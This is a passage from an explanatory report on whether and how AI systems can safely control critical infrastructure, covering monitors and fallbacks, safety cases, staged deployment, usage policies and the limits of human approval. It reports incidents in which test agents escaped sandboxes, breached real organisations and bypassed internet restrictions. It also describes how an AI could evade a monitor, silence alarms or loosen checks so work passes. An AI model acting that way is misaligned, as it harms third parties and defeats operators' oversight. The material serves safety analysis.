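Engineers can avoid most of these problems by making safety depend on something simpler than the AI, much as they do when protecting a boiler. A small monitoring program checks whether the system is about to go outside safe limits. If it is, the monitor disconnects the AI and hands control to a fallback. Only the monitor, the fallback and the equipment that connects them need the highest level of assurance.

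Take an AI that flies an uncrewed cargo plane at 100 metres per second. Its monitor has to stop it from hitting the ground.

1. Engineers state the limit in terms that instruments can measure. Here, the plane must stay at least 50 metres above the ground.
2. They choose a fallback. A basic autopilot will level the wings and pull up at twice the force of gravity, which bends the plane's path into an upward curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres.
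3. They calculate how much height the fallback needs. In a 20-degree dive, the plane loses about 62 metres in the curve and another 34 metres if the controls take a second to respond. With the 50-metre limit, that makes 146 metres.
4. Many times a second, the monitor recalculates this figure for the plane's current speed and angle, and compares it with the height above the highest ground ahead. Above that height, the AI can fly as it likes. Once the plane comes down to it, the autopilot pulls up.

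The US Air Force already protects human pilots in this way. Since 2014 its F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts a collision with the ground, takes over from a pilot who does not react, and pulls the aircraft up.

#### How the monitor reduces the evidence needed

Suppose that without protection the AI would fly into the ground once in 1,000 hours, a terrible record, and that the monitor and fallback fail once in every million times they are needed. The plane will then crash once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, the operator could show that the AI's failure rate is no worse than this with 3,000 hours in which the monitor never had to step in, and do the same for the monitor and fallback with 3 million successful simulated rescues. At ten seconds each, one computer could run the simulations in about a year.

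Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that the monitor is correct, because its rule has only a few variables. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that such proofs are practical only if designers plan for them from the start. Capable AI could reduce the work involved by writing proofs that a conventional program checks.

Multiplying the two probabilities is justified only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the AI does. If both read the same faulty altimeter, the AI may dive while the monitor detects nothing wrong. An AI trying to crash the plane, or one controlled by an attacker, could also look for valleys where the monitor's map is out of date. The proof therefore has to cover every command the AI could send, however unlikely, and the AI must have no way to alter the map, the monitor or the switch.

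If those conditions hold, the operator can replace the AI without proving again that the plane will avoid the ground. This removes much of the difficulty with updates and with models that behave differently in tests. It also supports the expansion view, because an operator could give direct control to an AI that nobody fully understands. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar approach for AI in infrastructure software, with narrow permissions, isolated systems, a way to undo changes, and human approval for some steps.

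#### Where monitors fail

A monitor's usefulness depends on the state it can switch to. A train can usually stop, but a plane needs a fallback that can fly it until it lands. A power grid cannot simply stop either. A fallback that worked when the AI took over may also become unsuitable later. For example, if the AI runs the grid closer to its limits than the old software could manage, switching back to that software in a crisis could make things worse.

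The monitor also has to detect the danger. Height above ground is easy to measure, but a closed freeway lane is harder to detect. A monitor that kept a Waymo out of construction zones would have to recognise cones, signs and workers, which the AI failed to do. It would probably need a learned model, and someone would then have to show that this model is safe too. In a hospital, a monitor can limit the dose of a drug but cannot tell whether the patient needs a different one.

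Harm can build up from actions that are each within the limits. An AI that runs a reservoir might stay within the permitted flow every day and still leave a city short of water by the end of summer. Engineers could add a limit on the water level, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

Tight limits also cost money. Setting the cargo plane's monitor to take over at 500 metres would be safer but would interrupt many normal landing approaches. The operator would have a reason to loosen the limits, and with a good record it might do so without new evidence.

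Monitors therefore make direct AI control easiest to justify where an operator can define the danger with a few measurements and the system has a safe state to switch to. Boilers and individual machines often meet both conditions, but decisions in a regional emergency mostly do not.

### Safety cases

An operator still has to combine test results, proofs and operating experience into one argument, called a safety case. Waymo describes a safety case as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

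The main claim for the cargo plane might be that it will hit the ground no more than once in a billion hours. That claim depends on smaller ones: the monitor detects every dangerous dive in time, the fallback can recover from it, and the AI cannot disable either. The evidence would include the mathematical proof, the simulated rescues and an inspection of the hardware. Setting out the argument like this helps critics find gaps. A critic might ask what happens if the plane is low on fuel, or whether anything protects it from other aircraft.

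A safety case can also include evidence other than miles driven. Waymo simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can show that an AI avoids human mistakes, but they don't include crashes that only an AI would cause.

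The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the system approved. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Waymo says it assesses every new release before using it, so it presumably also judged its cars ready for freeways before California removed them from those roads.

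An independent reviewer can help, but needs enough knowledge and access to challenge the developer. A small water company that buys an AI will rarely have either. It might have to accept a safety case that the vendor wrote for a typical plant whose pumps and sensors differ from its own.

### Approving changes in advance

Even a good safety case goes out of date when the AI changes. To deal with this problem in medical devices, a US law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

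Under the agency's guidance on AI devices, such a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might allow the company to retrain the software for new scanner models and release each new version if it still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a set of test scans. If the company wants the software to recommend treatment as well, it has to apply again because that is a new use.

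This solves much of the problem with updates for a narrow device, because the manufacturer controls each change and can say beforehand what it will affect. It works less well for general-purpose models. A utility that builds its control software on another company's model doesn't decide how that model changes, and a single update may alter the model's knowledge, reasoning and response to unusual instructions. The utility could keep one version, but it would miss later improvements and might be left without a working model when the developer withdrew that version.

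Electricity regulators could do something similar by letting a utility install any update that passes a fixed set of simulated emergencies. The test would cover only emergencies that someone had thought to include, and a developer who knew what they were could train the model specifically to handle them. The regulator would therefore have to keep some of the simulations secret and add new ones after each real incident.

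## How do operators and AI developers keep systems in tests and limited roles?

Operators usually give an AI more access in small steps, so that staff can check the results of each step and stop before the next. Developers also limit their most capable models through usage terms, restricted releases and sandboxes, which are test environments that should have no route to real systems. Limits work best when equipment outside the AI enforces them. In 2026, several sandboxes failed to contain AI agents during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

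### From simulation to direct control

Suppose a water company wants an AI to set the speed of its pumps. It would normally go through four steps.

| Step | What the AI can do | What the company needs to see before going further | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run a computer model of the pumps | Safe water pressure in simulated droughts, burst pipes and sensor failures | The test engineers |
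| Running beside the live system | Read real data and record the speeds it would have chosen | Choices that the staff can explain, even when sensors are faulty | The test engineers, with no effect on the water supply |
| Advisory use | Recommend speeds to the staff | Lower energy use and no pressure problems when staff follow the advice | The staff, by ignoring it |
| Direct control in a narrow range | Set speeds within limits that separate equipment enforces | A long record within the limits, and successful switches back to the old controls | The staff or the separate equipment |

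CISA recommends much the same order in its December 2025 guidance and treats the move to live equipment as another stage of testing.

The first step needs a good simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a physics-based one for the company's data centres. Meta used it to train a program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the best score. Since 2021 the company has used AI to set the flow of cooling air. In one pilot region, this cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%.

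Many sites have no such simulator. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had to train an AI for two commercial sites on data from the real equipment. The old controller followed fixed rules, so its records showed very little about what other settings would do. Models trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other data, without using the settings. Their predictions were accurate as long as the old controller was in charge, but an AI could not have used them to choose settings. The same problem limits what a company can learn by running an AI beside a live system.

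The team found the fault by having each model predict the effect of a change, such as moving the chillers' target temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predictions with what cooling experts expected. A water company that only checked whether its AI's forecasts came true would miss a fault like this.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google is the best-known case of an operator moving an AI from advice to direct control. Google (2014) started by using neural networks to model how its data centres used energy. In July 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind (2016), announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. DataCenterNews Asia quotes Google as saying this equalled a 15% cut in the site's overhead, the energy used for anything except computing. At this stage the AI only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to follow each one,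 according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

By August 2018 the AI was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, trace the idea to staff who had been using the AI's recommendations. The staff had learned from the recommendations, for instance, that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But following them took too much effort and supervision, so the staff asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

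The people whose approval was the safeguard therefore pushed for direct control themselves. This supports the expansion view, since the advice was useful enough to follow but carrying it out by hand was too much work. The same could happen wherever an AI gives good advice every few minutes.

#### How the controller works

Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre to an AI in the cloud. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use. The AI discards any action that it has low confidence in or that would break the staff's safety limits, and sends the best remaining option back to the data centre. There, a local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

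Staff commands override the AI's, and staff can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the fixed rules that ran it before. If the AI violates a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually to avoid jolting the equipment.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving, compared with performance before AI control, grew from 12% at the start of direct control to around 30% nine months later. That is less than the 40% figure from 2016, although the two may not measure quite the same thing. One reason is that Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than would have saved the most energy, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Widening limits like this draws less attention than the original decision to hand over control.

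Google had an easier choice than most operators of critical systems. It owned the building, the equipment and the AI, so it would have paid for most of the damage from overheated servers. It could also go back to the old rules within moments. The case is good evidence that a company will give AI direct control under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence that an operator would do so on a regional grid, where a failure would mostly harm other people, or with a general-purpose model, since Google's controller did one narrow job.

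#### What has happened since

Google's public figures for savings from AI cooling in its own data centres appear to stop in 2018. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used an average of 1.09 units of energy for each unit that reached the computers. Cooling and other overhead therefore took about 8% of the total, so cutting cooling energy by another 30% would save less than 2.5% of the electricity.

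Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says AI is increasingly common in data-centre cooling, but still gives Google's 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark. It warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. It is also unclear what type of AI Google's system uses. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might instead be a controller that predicts the results of each action and picks the best one.

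The trials that Luo and colleagues ran are better documented. One was at a university and the other at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and the ordinary controller alternated days for three months. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The team alternated the controllers to make the comparison fair, but it also meant staff knew the fallback still worked, because it ran every second day.

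Setting the limits was difficult, partly because site managers could recognise when something was wrong but struggled to list every such situation in advance. The final system had 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on conditions such as water temperature. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, so engineers had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary.

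The trials give good evidence about energy use but little about rare failures. The AI ran each site for about 45 days. By the rule of three, even a perfect record could not rule out a serious failure every 15 days on average. The trials also took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved the least energy in hot weather, when demand was high and the equipment was already close to its maximum. A grid operator would most want to know how an AI behaves under that strain.

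### Barriers around the AI

#### One-way data export

A plant can send data to an AI through a connection that carries nothing back. The strictest version is a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. An AI on the receiving side cannot send commands through it, regardless of its capabilities or goals. CISA recommends one-way transfer when data goes to business networks, with a data store in between where staff can audit what leaves the plant.

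This is probably the best barrier an operator has, but it works only while the AI is limited to giving advice. Direct control from outside the plant needs a path back in, as Google's cloud-based controller did. The operator therefore has to give up the barrier when the AI's mistakes begin to affect the equipment directly. It can replace some of that protection with a return path that accepts only a few kinds of message, such as a pump speed between 40% and 60% of the maximum. It could also install the AI inside the plant, though someone would still have to bring in updates.

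#### Limited permissions

Engineers can give an AI its own account, with access only to what its task requires. Deciding what access to give is hard when the task is broad. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent must be able to read the logs, change the settings and rerun the job. But the same access would let it make the job finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the check that shows the physics has gone wrong.

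The water company could have the same trouble if its AI may change alarm settings as well as pump speeds, because the AI could silence a pressure alarm by raising the threshold. The company would be safer if it let the AI change the speeds and left the alarm settings to its engineers. DeBardeleben argues that controls should be stricter the more an AI can change and the harder the change is to undo.

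#### Change control and dual approval

Change control is the procedure companies use before they alter important equipment or software. Someone writes a request, others review and test the change, and the team agrees on when to make it and how to reverse it. CISA suggests putting an AI's recommendations through the same procedure. It works only if people follow it and know the state of the equipment, and the technician whose router installation led to November's ground stop did not.

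Change control suits a maintenance plan that changes once a week, but it's far too slow for a cooling system that gets new settings every five minutes. Once an AI controls a system directly, the procedure can still cover the AI's software updates and the limits on what it may do, but not its individual actions.

Dual approval means that two people or systems must agree before a change takes effect. In DeBardeleben's version, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. If the AI proposed a wider range of pump speeds, an engineer might approve it and someone outside the project might check the logs a month later. A second AI could also do the checking if it were unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first.

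### What developers' terms allow

Developers can forbid a use in their contracts even where the law allows it. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, customers may not automate high-stakes actions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. The rule covers actions that materially affect someone's safety or access to essential services, so a utility would break it by letting an OpenAI model cut off a district's electricity without such review.

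OpenAI's *Usage policies* of November 2025 used the word "decisions" where the new text uses "actions". The new word fits AI agents better, because an agent might carry out a dangerous step without making the decision behind it. But OpenAI does not specify whether the review must come before the action or how thorough it must be. It may also exempt individual partners with suitable safeguards from some of its rules.

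Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its version of November 2026, is more permissive about control and more exact about safeguards. It forbids customers to use the company's Claude models to disrupt critical infrastructure, but not to help run it. Where a model controls equipment capable of what Anthropic calls high-risk physical actions, three conditions apply:

- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
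- The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person steps in or the connection to Anthropic fails.
- The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any safety limits, such as those on pressure, voltage or energy output.

These terms don't require a person to approve each action, so they allow an AI to control a system directly while a person watches. Like other requirements for monitors and fallbacks, they would be easier to meet for a boiler than for a power grid.

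Anthropic has also tightened its terms for utilities. It explained in its 2025 *Usage policy update* that its high-risk requirements applied to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so a power company using Claude internally would mostly have been exempt. The new requirements cover anyone who uses the models to control critical equipment. These stricter terms can be read as evidence for the restriction view. But Anthropic has also written down the conditions under which its general-purpose model may operate machinery, and the fact that it expects to need them can be read as evidence for the expansion view.

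Enforcement is difficult in both cases. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can suspend those who break the rules, but it sees only what passes through the model, and a reply of "52" could be a pump speed or an exam mark. Suspending a utility at short notice could also be dangerous if its staff had no working fallback. Developers have even less control over models that anyone can download and run.

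In a statement defending its agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI criticised other laboratories for using usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. The criticism applies equally to usage policies for power stations.

### Restricted releases

A developer can also decide who gets a model. According to DeBardeleben, Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rarely misbehaved, but warned that their hacking ability could do serious damage without safeguards. It therefore offered Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two, only through a programme for trusted customers.

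The US government later barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. After the government lifted the restriction, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide but at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Any utility that relied on either model in its daily operations would have lost access through no fault of its own. An operator that depends on a leading model therefore needs a fallback in case a political decision or a technical failure makes the model unavailable.

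Restricted release limits who can use a model, but not what approved customers connect it to. It may even bring the most capable models to critical systems early, through security programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak for America.

#### What does "laboratory use" restrict?

A general-purpose model needs much less preparation than Google's cooling controller, which engineers had to build for particular equipment and which could do nothing else. If a developer sells the model it also uses for research, a customer can connect it to a pump through ordinary software. People sometimes take comfort in the most advanced AI still being in the laboratory. That made sense for the cooling controller, but a developer's research on its own copy of a general-purpose model doesn't limit what customers do with theirs.

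Research inside the company can affect customers too. Claude Code reportedly writes most of its own code, so a mistake it makes at Anthropic could reach thousands of businesses in the next update. Good testing would catch many such mistakes, but the AI can still affect the software that a power station's engineers use without controlling the station's equipment.

A model under test may also have fewer restrictions than the one on sale, because developers switch off some refusals to find out what the model could do if someone misused it. The sandbox then has to contain this less restricted version.

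### When test agents reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. DeBardeleben reports that the agents ran on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. OpenAI had told them to pursue advanced hacking and had made them less likely to refuse such work. With no person directing the individual steps, the agents got out of the test environment and, while looking for solutions to the benchmark, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

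METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts. The sandbox had failed to contain the agents, and OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted the company in time.

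Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Two leading developers therefore made serious containment mistakes within a few months, so carelessness at one company does not fully explain them.

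#### How much protection does a sandbox give?

DeBardeleben argues that calling the OpenAI system rogue is misleading because, on the available evidence, it kept pursuing the task it had been given. Making the model more obedient would not necessarily have helped, since its instructions were to hack and the boundary that made them safe to follow was gone. An agent can do real damage outside a sandbox even if it has no goal of escaping or harming anyone.

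These tests were an unusually hard case because OpenAI was measuring the same skill a model needs to break out of a sandbox, and had removed some of the model's restraint. A water company that tests a small pump-control model on a simulator has little reason to fear the same result. But a general-purpose agent tested the same way would still have its hacking ability, even if its task were to save electricity.

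A sandbox also has to be separated from everything else, but a utility's test environment often needs live data, software updates and remote access for the vendor. Somebody has to configure each of these connections correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic employ AI security specialists and still got it wrong. A small utility with one network engineer should probably assume that its sandbox might fail too, and keep the test computers off any network that leads to the plant.

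#### Pauses and a shelved model

Both developers slowed down afterwards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had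 probed US government websites.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The shelved release is better evidence for the restriction view than the pauses. A company under heavy competitive pressure held back a finished product because of the fault that would most worry a power station's operators. The pauses came after agents had already reached other organisations' systems, and customers kept access to the models they were using. However, OpenAI chose the tests for the shelved release, judged the results and could reverse its decision. A utility has no say over when the next model is ready, so it would still have to run its own trials, starting with a simulation.

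## Does human approval keep control in human hands?

OpenAI's terms, CISA's advice and many companies' procedures rely on a person to review what an AI does. Whether this keeps people in control depends largely on what the reviewer knows. An engineer who has looked at the instruments can recognise a bad switching command and refuse it, but one who has seen only the AI's explanation mostly has to trust it. In recent experiments, people often approved harmful actions that they were free to refuse.

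### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, top executives have formal authority over their divisions but often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects because the divisions know more about them.

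In the model, a boss and a subordinate choose between projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The boss's favourite would earn a profit of *B*. The subordinate's favourite would earn *αB* on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her interests. The boss finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the subordinate finds out with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect to earn

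*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. The boss could overrule him but has no reason to.

A boss who knows everything gains (1 − *αe*)*B* more than one who knows nothing. If *e* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.6, that is 70% of *B*, so investigating is well worth her time. If both are 0.99, it is only 2% of *B*. The better the subordinate, the less the boss gains by checking, even if she is perfectly diligent.

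If the subordinate is an AI, this explains how the rules can still require human approval while the AI decides in practice. As the AI improves, the engineer who checks its commands finds fewer errors and sensibly spends the time on something else. The calculation uses averages, though, and an AI that is excellent on average may still make a disastrous mistake. Aghion and Tirole accept that a boss may want to keep formal authority because her subordinate could sometimes impose very bad decisions. But the right to refuse those decisions helps her only if she knows enough to use it.

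A supervisor with too much work and too little time also loses real authority to subordinates. In companies this has a benefit, because people show more initiative when their boss is too busy to overrule them. An AI doesn't need that encouragement, so its operator loses control and gains only the time saved on review.

The AI can also shape a decision by choosing what the reviewer sees. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on every decision. Its vendor then shares that authority, because training limits what the model will recommend and customers cannot change those limits. Park compared two versions of Meta's Llama model on 20 decisions with two options each. The version trained to follow the developer's values was much less able to change its recommendation when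 the circumstances changed. An engineer who saw only that version's advice might never learn of a good case for the other option.

### Fifty-eight seconds per decision

Suppose one engineer reviews 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, that leaves about 58 seconds for each. If one recommendation in 5,000 would do serious harm, the engineer will see one every ten shifts on average. An engineer who catches 60% of them lets one through about every 25 shifts, or about every eight days if the utility staffs the desk around the clock.

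The table shows what happens if the AI gets safer, the engineer gets less alert, or both.

| Harmful recommendations | Share the engineer catches | One gets through every | The engineer stops one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 60% | 25 shifts | 17 shifts |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 11 shifts | 100 shifts |
| 1 in 50,000 | 60% | 250 shifts | 167 shifts |
| 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 111 shifts | 1,000 shifts |

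If the AI becomes ten times safer and the engineer stays equally alert, the arrangement becomes ten times safer. But if the AI's good record makes the engineer complacent, and the share of harmful commands the engineer catches falls to 10%, the arrangement becomes only a little more than four times safer. The engineers at that desk then stop about one harmful command every eleven months. A manager looking for savings would see several salaries spent on approvals that almost never change anything.

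The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully the engineer checks recommendations. When one recommendation in 5,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.98% of them. The utility would learn more by occasionally inserting fake harmful commands that cannot reach the equipment and counting how often the staff refuse them.

### Watching and forgetting

Checking a machine's work gets harder the longer the machine does it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants whose staff had gone from running the equipment to watching computers run it. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including emergencies that nobody planned for. But people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a plant uses a computer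 to make a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the staff can't check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people lose skills they don't use. An experienced engineer who has spent years watching may have lost the skill to run the plant by hand, and newer colleagues may never have done it. Approval may therefore work best in the first years after a company introduces an AI, while the reviewers still remember how to do the job. The company also decides during those years whether the arrangement is safe.

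There is some recent evidence from medicine that relying on AI can erode skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, these were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose much skill.

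### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An engineer makes an error of commission by opening a breaker because the AI wrongly recommended it, and an error of omission by missing an overheating transformer because the AI didn't flag it. A rule that requires human approval can prevent only errors of commission, because in an error of omission the engineer has no recommendation to review.

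The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Control-room operators would probably also correct fewer mistakes if they could approve an AI's command with one click but had to write a reason for refusing it.

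Experts also sometimes accept wrong advice from an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

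Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A grid engineer with a fast, independent simulator might be able to check an answer that easily, but not one who has to judge an unfamiliar emergency from a paragraph of fluent text.

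Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence. Control-room staff should therefore do better than the online workers. But a short experiment can't show how they would do after a year of nearly perfect advice.

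### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents make the reviewer's job harder because a single task can involve hundreds of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

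Another group set rules in advance and saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average, but its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of its members had told the assistant to ask first, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Evidently, reducing the number of requests isn't enough to make people careful. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much control people have. Some may have approved actions because they liked the extra help, since 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

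Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which only 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. The company had hired them for a coding study without telling them that it was studying their approvals. The command appeared in one permission request partway through each session. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

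An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked only to just under 90%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a grid. But the dangerous command was easier to recognise than many bad switching commands would be. If the engineer with 500 recommendations caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, one would get through about every 12 shifts. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

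#### From approving to watching

People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users.

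Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). On Anthropic's wider service, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

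These figures support the expansion view, since users widened an AI's permissions based on their own experience rather than formal safety evidence. However, the figures come mostly from programming, where people can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to classify agents' actions on its wider service and rated only 0.8% as irreversible. Most control-room engineers also can't change an AI's permissions with a keystroke, but they can still approve its commands without reading them.

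People also stop checking for reasons other than growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to finish. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the action went through under automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup" looks routine whatever code the file contains.

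### Alternatives to approving every action

Many oversight policies depend on a level of attention that these studies rarely found. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A utility could meet the EU's oversight duties without measuring how many bad commands its staff catch.

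Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human approval of every action to become a rubber stamp or lose out to less safe alternatives. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they suggest audits, monitoring that brings in a person only when the AI behaves in ways the company doesn't expect, and making the AI's actions reversible where possible. An AI could also learn to pass uncertain decisions to a person, and simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones.

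Monitoring is a good substitute for approval in routine adjustments, but a poor one for fast actions with lasting effects. Aghion and Tirole's theory helps explain why. They describe an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later. She does so only when letting it continue would do more harm than stopping it. Reversing a change in pump speed does almost no harm, so engineers who monitor the pumps can correct even small mistakes. But once a regional blackout has begun, no later command can undo the effects of the hours hospitals have already spent without power.

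### When approval does work

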